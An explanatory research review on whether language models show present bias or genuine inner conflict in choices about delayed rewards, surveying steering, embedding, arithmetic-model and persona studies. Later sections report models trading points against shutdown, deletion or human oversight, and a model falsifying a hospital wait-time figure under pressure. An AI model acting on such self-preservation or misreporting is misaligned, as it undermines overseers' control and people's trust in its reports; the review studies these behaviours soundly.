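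A disconnection between the written reasoning and the answer therefore seems more likely than a conflict between motives. Researchers could test this by keeping the sums fixed and replacing the model's reasoning with an argument for waiting, then keeping the reasoning fixed and changing the sums. If only the sums affected the answer, the written argument would play no part in the decision. If both did, researchers could use patching to find where in the model their effects combine. The patching described above used the version of the model that doesn't write out reasoning, so it can't explain these contradictions.

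### Risk and patience on one direction

A change in a model's attitude to risk can also change how patient it looks. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs Mirrors Human Biases*, studied several models' choices about lotteries, delayed rewards and sharing money. Using prompts that drew out cautious or adventurous answers, they found a single direction in the models' activity that ordered the models' choices between lotteries.

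Steering the models towards risk-seeking along this direction also lowered their discount rates, and steering them towards risk aversion raised the rates. Among people, by contrast, those who are more risk-averse tend to be more patient. The same steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models shared money, and that effect varied from model to model.

Ordinary calculation could produce this link. Suppose a payment of $120 in a month has a 10 percent chance of never arriving. A chooser who is neutral about risk values it at $108 and turns down $100 today. A risk-averse chooser, whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, values it at the certain sum s for which

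√s = 0.9 × √120

This gives an s of $97.20, so the chooser takes the $100. Neither chooser cares when the money arrives. They differ only in how much they dislike the risk.

The result is evidence against one simple form of imitation, because a model that copied how these traits are correlated across people would show the opposite pattern. But the model could have learned its pattern from human advice. For example, the proverb that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush recommends choosing a reward that is both certain and immediate.

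The direction might also mainly affect how attractive the model finds large numbers, rather than its attitude to risk. Risky options usually offer a bigger prize than safe ones, and later payments are usually bigger than earlier ones, so a model steered toward large numbers would look both more willing to take risks and more patient. To rule this out, researchers could steer models on choices where the safe option contains the largest number, such as a choice between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $90.

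### Large sums and words about the future

Models may also link sums of money to time through the words that tend to appear around those sums. Models represent words and phrases as lists of numbers called embeddings, which tend to be close together when the words appear in similar contexts. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found that the embeddings of large sums are closer than those of small sums to the embeddings of words about delay and the future.

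The preprint proposes that this closeness makes models more patient with large sums. People mention $50,000 when writing about mortgages and pensions, and $5 when writing about lunch, so a large sum could make the later option seem a better fit. This effect would not involve any feeling of temptation. The preprint suggests that some human biases may also come partly from how language organises ideas.

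The link between a model's embeddings of large sums and its patience with them is so far only a correlation. A fixed cost of waiting would also make a model more patient with large sums, because a $5 cost matters for $10 but hardly matters for $10,000. Researchers could test the two explanations by moving the embedding of a large sum closer to words about the present without changing the amount. If this made the model less patient, the association would be affecting its choice.

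Even then, associations with the sums alone could not explain a preference reversal. The sums in "$100 today or $120 in a month" stay the same when both payments come a year later, so an explanation would also have to involve the words for the dates.

### A model that learned only arithmetic

A model trained on human text may have learned human habits from it. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model on a million equations and no sentences to remove this influence. A typical equation, 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, calculates the present value of receiving $1 after one period and $10 after two at a discount factor of 0.8. The model had about 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern chatbot.

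Zhu and colleagues took choices people had already made between options such as $13 now and $80 in 30 days, and turned each one into a calculation using a fixed discount factor. They fed the calculation to the trained model and recorded its internal activity for each option and for the difference between them. They then fitted a statistical formula to predict from this activity how often people chose each option. The model made no choices itself, and only the formula was fitted to human choices.

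To see what training contributed, the researchers compared several versions of the model. One was untrained, with random internal numbers. Others learned from equations whose answers often had the wrong sign. Some saw all sums equally often, while others saw them about as often as they occur in British bank records. The table gives the percentage of the variation in human choices that the formula explained on data not used for fitting. One set of choices came from 221 people and the other from about 12,900.

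| Source of the activity | 221 people | 12,900 people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.3 | 50.4 |
| Sums equally common, scrambled answers | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Realistic sums, scrambled answers | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| Sums equally common, correct answers | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| Realistic sums, correct answers | 57.1 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3 70B reading the choice in words | 52.7 | 89.9 |

Training on correct arithmetic clearly helped in the larger set, but in the smaller one the models trained on scrambled answers did nearly as well. The untrained model's 50 percent in the larger set is also a reason for caution, because even random internal numbers turn a calculation into many features, which a flexible formula can use to fit human choices.

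The formula predicted people's choices well from Llama 3 70B's internal activity, but the model's own choice probabilities explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variation. A model whose activity can be used to predict human choices therefore does not necessarily choose as people do.

### Whether arithmetic produces present bias

Zhu and colleagues also examined how the model trained on realistic sums represented discount factors for delays of 0 to 30 days. When they reduced its activity to a single dimension, distant days lay closer together than near ones, and a hyperbola fitted the pattern. They suggest that human-like biases can arise from a model's task and how it handles numbers, without any human stories in its training data. People's departures from rational choice might likewise come mainly from errors of calculation. This fits Enke, Graeber and Oprea's finding that people produce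 a hyperbolic pattern even when no one has to wait.

The arithmetic model is weaker evidence for errors of calculation than that experiment is. Its representation of time was curved, but it still gave the correct answer about 98 percent of the time on equations like those it was trained on. A curved representation does not by itself cause impatient choices.

The fitted curve had a k of 0.08, within the usual human range, but this match means little because the researchers had first stretched the scale to run from 0 to 1, which affects how steep the curve looks. The curve looked less human in models trained on unrealistic or scrambled equations, which is a more interesting result.

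The coding of delays is another problem. It uses a discount factor of 0.85 a year and treats 0.98 a month and 0.99 a day as equivalent. But 0.99 a day compounds to 0.74 over 30 days, so a payment due in 30 days loses 26 percent of its value, while one due in a month loses 2 percent. The correct daily factor is about 0.9996. If a set of questions gives short delays in days and long ones in months or years, this coding by itself makes value fall steeply at first and slowly later.

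The experiment still shows that a network never trained on text about temptation, and with no rewards to pursue, can contain patterns that help predict human impatience. So finding such patterns in a chatbot would not show that it has competing motives. But the experiment doesn't show that chatbots' own impatience comes from arithmetic, since they were also trained on human stories about temptation.

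### Base models and assistants

Another way to study the effect of training is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant that developers train it to become. If the assistant is more patient than the base model, the later training has probably made it more prudent. If the assistant is less patient, that training may have taught it human preferences, as Bini and colleagues suggest. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that the later training makes models look more human.

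Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared two finished versions of Qwen3-4B but did not test the base version. With a deadline of two years, the hybrid version chose the ten-year payment 82 percent of the time, even though that payment would arrive too late. The newer version chose according to the order of the options, so it picked the ten-year payment 50 percent of the time. With no deadline, both versions nearly always chose to wait.

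Later training can therefore greatly change how a model handles time. Yet patching gave very similar results for the two versions, so knowing which layers matter is not enough to predict what a model will choose.

Comparing the assistant with a base model would need care, because a base model continues text instead of answering questions. Researchers might give it a half-completed questionnaire, but that format suggests a human respondent and could make the base model look impatient for the same reason that a persona does. Giving the finished assistant the same questionnaire would help separate the effect of training from the effect of the format.

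### What two competing valuations would look like

Present bias can come from one valuation or from two. In the beta-delta model with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting, the value of a set of rewards is

U = 0.7 × (all rewards) + 0.3 × (immediate rewards only)

This is the usual formula written another way. The first term is a patient valuation that treats all dates alike, and the second counts only what is available now. The two terms give 70 + 30 = 100 for $100 today and 84 + 0 = 84 for $120 in a month. A model would make the same choices whether it computed the terms separately or applied a single discount, so only examining its internals could show which it does.

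If a model computes them separately, patching or steering should be able to remove one and leave the other. The table shows how the model's values for the $100 and the $120 would change.

| Intervention | $100 today or $120 in a month | Same pair, a year off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 against 84: takes $100 | 70 against 84: prefers $120 |
| Remove the immediate part | 70 against 84: waits for $120 | 70 against 84: prefers $120 |
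| Remove the patient part | 30 against 0: takes $100 | 0 against 0: no preference |

The second row is the most distinctive because removing the immediate part would change the near choice but not the distant one, whereas a general increase in patience would usually raise the value of the $120 relative to the $100 in both. This evidence would be convincing only if the same part also worked for other rewards, such as points or marshmallows, and didn't just respond to the word "today".

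Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closest to looking for something like this. They estimated which of the model's components contributed most to short-term answers and which to long-term ones. The highest-ranked components in the two lists overlapped only a little, but the overlap grew as they included more components. They interpret this as a shared system for handling time, with some specialised parts.

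This is weak evidence for two valuations. Any system that chooses between two answers can have parts that favour each. No component accounted for as much as 1 percent of the total effect, so small errors could easily change which ones ranked highest. The comparison also separated short-term from long-term answers, whereas a test for present bias would need to separate immediate rewards from all later ones.

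For the pair of prompts with and without the eight-month deadline, the researchers copied activity from the run with the deadline into the other run. The model was most uncertain when they copied at layers 22 and 23, where its uncertainty matched a choice among four equally likely pieces of text. Copying at earlier or later layers left it nearly certain. But the researchers created this uncertainty by mixing two runs that led to different answers, so it doesn't show a conflict within the model. Evidence of such a conflict would have to come from a single unaltered run.

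## How to tell imitation from inner conflict

Suppose a model's preference between the $100 and the $120 reverses when both payments are delayed by a year. Measurements inside models can't yet show what causes such a reversal. Changing the experiment can narrow down the possible causes, because different causes would produce different results.

### Five explanations and their predictions

At least five things could produce the reversal:

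- Copying: the model answers as it expects a person to answer, or as textbooks report that people answer.
- Word association: some words tend to occur together, such as small sums with "today" and large sums with "years", and the model picks the option whose words fit best.
- Faulty calculation: the model tries to work out which option is worth more, but makes errors or looks only one step ahead.
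- Advice: the model allows for things that would matter to a real user, such as a need for cash or the risk that a promised payment never arrives.
- Conflict: the model ranks the $120 higher in advance, but another motive favours the $100 and grows stronger once the money is available immediately.

The table shows what should happen to the reversal, and to demand for a restriction, if each of these were the only cause. These predictions follow from the definitions. The no-delay task is Enke and colleagues' test with shrinking sums and immediate payment. None of the studies described so far made all five changes with the same model.

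| Explanation | No delay | Unfamiliar reward | Different persona | Told the study is famous | Restriction costs something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fades, unless the model also copies people's arithmetic errors | Weakens, with less to copy | Follows what such a character is known for | Moves towards the reported result | Buys when people in similar stories would |
| Word association | Changes with the wording | Depends on the reward's name | Shifts even with irrelevant details | Depends on the added words | Depends on words like "temptation" more than on price |
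| Faulty calculation | Stays | Stays | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Buys useful and useless restrictions equally often |
| Advice | Disappears | Depends on what the user can do with it | Follows the person's needs | Hardly changes | Declines, unless the user wants help with self-control |
| Conflict | Disappears | Appears only if the model wants the reward | Remains when there is no persona | Remains | Pays up to the loss it foresees |

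Without a delay, the reversal should disappear whether it came from advice or from conflict. To tell which, researchers could keep the delay, guarantee the payment and tell the model that the user has plenty of cash. The reversal should then disappear if it came from advice, but not if it came from conflict.

Results from personas are less decisive. The large effect of child personas in the marshmallow game fits imitation, but a model that can play a child might also have its own pull toward the immediate reward, which only its choices without a persona could show.

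### Copying people when it costs something

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, measured copying with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the two were worth the same but that people preferred one. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, copying people did not reduce the payoff, and people's preference influenced the models' choices in 37.5 percent of sessions. When the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's value, the share fell to 17 percent.

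A model that only imitates people can also buy fewer restrictions as they become more expensive, so this pattern alone doesn't show inner conflict. A better sign is that the most the model will pay for a restriction matches the loss it predicts from its own later choices without one. The commitment test described earlier would measure this match.

The models also copied choices that revealed no preference for either currency. When the prompt said that people took 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal in value, the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before.

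In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After a summary reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. After one reporting a ratio of 1.07, GPT-4o's ratio was 1.04. Qwen's ratio changed much less, from 1.17 after the first summary to 1.05 after the second. GPT-4o adopted loss aversion even though the research presented it as a bias. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which is close to telling them to copy it.

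Recognising a study seems to matter less than having read its result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a set of human experiments rebuilt for models, includes a well-known question about whether people cause side effects intentionally. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source in every run and GPT-OSS-120B in 5 percent of runs, yet both matched people's answers almost perfectly. Both usually recognised a game about trust but matched people's choices badly. Neither experiment involved delay, but the results suggest that asking a model whether it knows the marshmallow test won't explain why it takes the smaller, earlier reward.

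A stronger test would give the model a description of a famous study with an invented result. In some sessions, the result would be that most people waited, and in others that most people gave in. If the model is imitating people, its choices should follow the stated result in both cases. The result should have less effect if the model has its own pull toward the earlier reward.

The advice explanation also has problems. Good advice should depend more on the user's situation than on the language of the question. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money models accept in return for an inconvenience to the user. Switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes as much as a hundredfold, and the pattern did not clearly follow the cost of living. Even when a model is choosing for a user, its choice can depend on factors that have little to do with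 the user.

### Rewards that never arrive

A conflict also requires something that attracts the model. In most of these experiments, the $100 is hypothetical, and the model couldn't spend it even if it were paid.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced money with things that might matter to an AI system. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. The stated goal was to maximise points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, a loss of capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The penalty or benefit had 11 levels, from 0 (none) to 10 (the maximum), and each model played 50 times at every level.

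A model that weighs points against a penalty should take the 3 points when the penalty is small and give them up when it is large. The penalty level had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version. Only five combinations met the researchers' standard for a coherent trade-off, which required a sizeable change in choices, either gradual or in a single clean switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the 3 points until the chance of deletion reached about 50 percent. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

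The 26 are hard to interpret because the prompt made points the goal. A model that always took 3 points may have had no preference about being shut down, or may have been following instructions.

Level 0 served as a control, since taking the 3 points then had no drawback. In two versions, the fitted curves imply that GPT-4o took them only about 10 percent of the time at this level, even though the shutdown in one lasted no time and the free time offered in the other was zero. The model seems to have reacted more to the words than to the consequences, as the word-association explanation predicts.

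Models might also avoid penalties just to keep earning points. To check, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for the explanation. But the final-round test had ten tries per level instead of 50, and the estimated effect of each level only shrank from 0.20 to 0.16. The smaller sample probably explains most of the lost significance.

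Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out the penalties or provide the free time. Another way to test whether a model wants something is to see if it will work to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* is a shorter account of the same research.

The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from a certain country, saving animals or enacting a policy. The rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94 percent of other choices by the same models. The models then entered a writing competition with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome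 in the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

The researchers made three other comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse when the prompt called for it. If the prompt had no effect, each version would win half the time.

| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
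| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better essays when told to try harder, but not when an outcome they preferred was at stake, even if that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Letting them reason before writing didn't help either.

A reader of the shorter account objected that the models could probably tell the sponsor was fictional. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a good answer, but it also suggests that some motives affect the writing more than others. The aversion to helping with harm, which developers train into models, had an effect, while the rankings of countries and animals, which developers presumably did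 not intend, had none. The experiment left out the strongest models and offered nothing to the model itself, so it can't rule out every kind of desire.

However, unpaid rewards can affect what models choose. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated moderately with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41). Promising $1,000 for a task made models more likely to pick it but did not reliably improve their work. The shorter account suggests in its discussion that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do, which would explain the correlation without any motivation.

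Tests of present bias record choices, so fictional money can influence their results even if the model doesn't want money. The model may be copying people, who tend to pick tasks that pay. *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses a design that could test this, because it separately varies whether the prompt offers pay and whether it asks the model to simulate human behaviour. If the offer mattered only when the prompt also asked for simulation, copying would be the likely cause. Other promises may have no effect. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), verbal incentives that restated a goal the model already had did not change its behaviour in any of four tasks.

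Researchers could avoid fictional rewards by offering something they can deliver. The models that Nahum and colleagues tested rated coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. Researchers could let a model doing a repetitive task choose between one coding task now and two later in the same session, then provide whichever it chose.

### Waiting that the model doesn't feel

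In most of these experiments, the delay is as artificial as the money, and models are poor at judging elapsed time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and two smaller open models how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed their work. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The open models' median estimates were closer, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the time each task took.

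Models also struggled to compare how long tasks would take. In 11 pairs where the task that looked harder was quicker, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. Models couldn't judge the time afterwards either. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about eight seconds, and 30 seconds for longer tasks with software tools that had taken ten minutes. Some of this error is unavoidable because the time depends on hardware and network delays that a model cannot observe.

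Some newer models can keep time with a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told models with software tools to work on a task for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. In a separate test, the models estimated how long a finished run had taken. Removing clues about time from the record made Astra's typical error 2.5 times as large and Fable's 1.9 times as large, which suggests that the models infer how long a run took from evidence in the text.

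In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the model appeared to finish its task and then put itself to sleep. A child in the marshmallow test can't skip the wait so easily.

None of this rules out present bias in a single choice about money. A person choosing between $100 today and $120 in a month hasn't felt the month pass either, and the formula for present bias uses only the stated dates. A model's choices could therefore fit the formula even if the model has no sense of duration.

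The marshmallow game is different because the wait itself is supposed to make holding out harder. Researchers could give a model something closer to a real wait by making it work through several pages of a dull task before it gets the larger reward.

### A later choice without a memory of the plan

Because a model has no memory between sessions, it may seem that it can't be in conflict with its earlier self and has no reason to protect a later session from a bad choice.

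Present bias doesn't require memory. Phelps and Pollak devised the beta-delta formula for successive generations, which don't share memories. Present bias needs only an earlier chooser that cares what the later one gets, and a later chooser that gives extra weight to the present. Demand for commitment also requires the earlier chooser to predict the later choice.

The more familiar kind of lapse, in which someone remembers deciding to wait but takes the reward anyway, requires memory. Researchers can test for it within one session, because the model's earlier statements remain in the text.

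Showing that a model cares about its later sessions is harder. *Beyond Mimicry* comes closest, since five of its eight models gave up points more often as the chance of deletion rose. But those five models may have drawn on stories about machines that fear deletion, and the game did not include a direct choice between a benefit now and one in a later session.

### When imitation becomes a disposition

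The strongest reply to these doubts is that imitation could produce a real inner conflict. A person may start drinking coffee to fit in with colleagues and end up wanting it. Similarly, a model trained on human text might learn to predict how people write about temptation by developing one internal process that ranks options by their long-term value and another that responds to whatever is available now. If these processes also governed the model's own choices, including choices about unfamiliar rewards, the model would have a real conflict that arose through imitation.

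This is a functional account, which identifies a motive by what triggers it, what it causes and how it interacts with other motives. It leaves open whether the model feels anything.

Some evidence suggests that training can determine whether a model acts on its own judgement. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) put models in situations where doing wrong would bring an advantage. In one, a hospital employee called Dana could lose her job if a bonus for short emergency-room waits isn't paid. The bonus requires an average wait under 30 minutes, but the actual average is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct said Dana should report the true figure when asked which option she should choose, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 tries.

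In scenarios that passed a screening for stable answers, the model acted against its own judgement about one time in five, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also showed a gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model. Later training therefore seems to affect whether the gap appears.

This gap between the model's judgement and its choices resembles a conflict, but faulty calculation may explain part of it. The model could reason in writing before it judged, but had to act by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices came closer to its judgement. The answer format can't explain the whole gap, though, because the scenarios without pressure used the same format. Also, the pressure was on Dana, so the model may have been predicting how someone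 in her position would behave.

Under the functional account, not every imitation is a conflict. A model may predict that a typical person would give in and give that answer, without any motive of its own to take the reward. The test with an invented study result could help distinguish the two cases. If the model waits whenever it reads that most people wait, its choice depends on its beliefs about people. If it still takes the reward, it is more likely to have a disposition of its own to do so.

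*Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce a human pattern through a mechanism nothing like the human one, so its answers to prompts are weak evidence of what causes the pattern. On a functional account, a model with inner conflict must have competing motives that interact, though the mechanism need not be human.

### What a conflict would still require

To show a conflict over time, a model would need to form a stable ranking of its options in advance, be pulled away from that ranking when it chooses, and respond in some way when it foresees that pull.

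The ranking should stay the same when the options are reordered, the question is reworded or a new session begins, and it should also guide the model's behaviour in other tasks. Abels and colleagues compared models' answers to 15 standard tests of preferences, such as concern for others and for the environment, with their choices in three games. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict the choices in the games, although a formula fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. So if a model says it will wait but then takes the money, the reason may simply be that its stated preferences don't guide its actions.

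To show a pull, researchers would need to rule out this general inconsistency. They could adapt the Dana experiment by asking for a plan and then a choice, once with an immediate treat and once without. A gap between plan and choice that appeared only with the treat would be better evidence of a pull than a broken plan alone. The model's written reasoning can't replace this comparison. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe Qwen3-4B's reasoning as justification after the fact.

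A model that foresees the pull might respond by paying for a restriction or taking a longer route that avoids the treat. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee the pull, would do neither, so a model that doesn't respond may still be in conflict. But without a response, a reversal may be only a change of ranking, and there is no sign that the model's long-term aims ever act against its impatience. Nobody appears to have tested a model for such a response, and the evidence for stable rankings and for pulls comes from different models and tasks. A convincing case for inner conflict would need to show a stable ranking, a pull and a response in one model, with the same reward.
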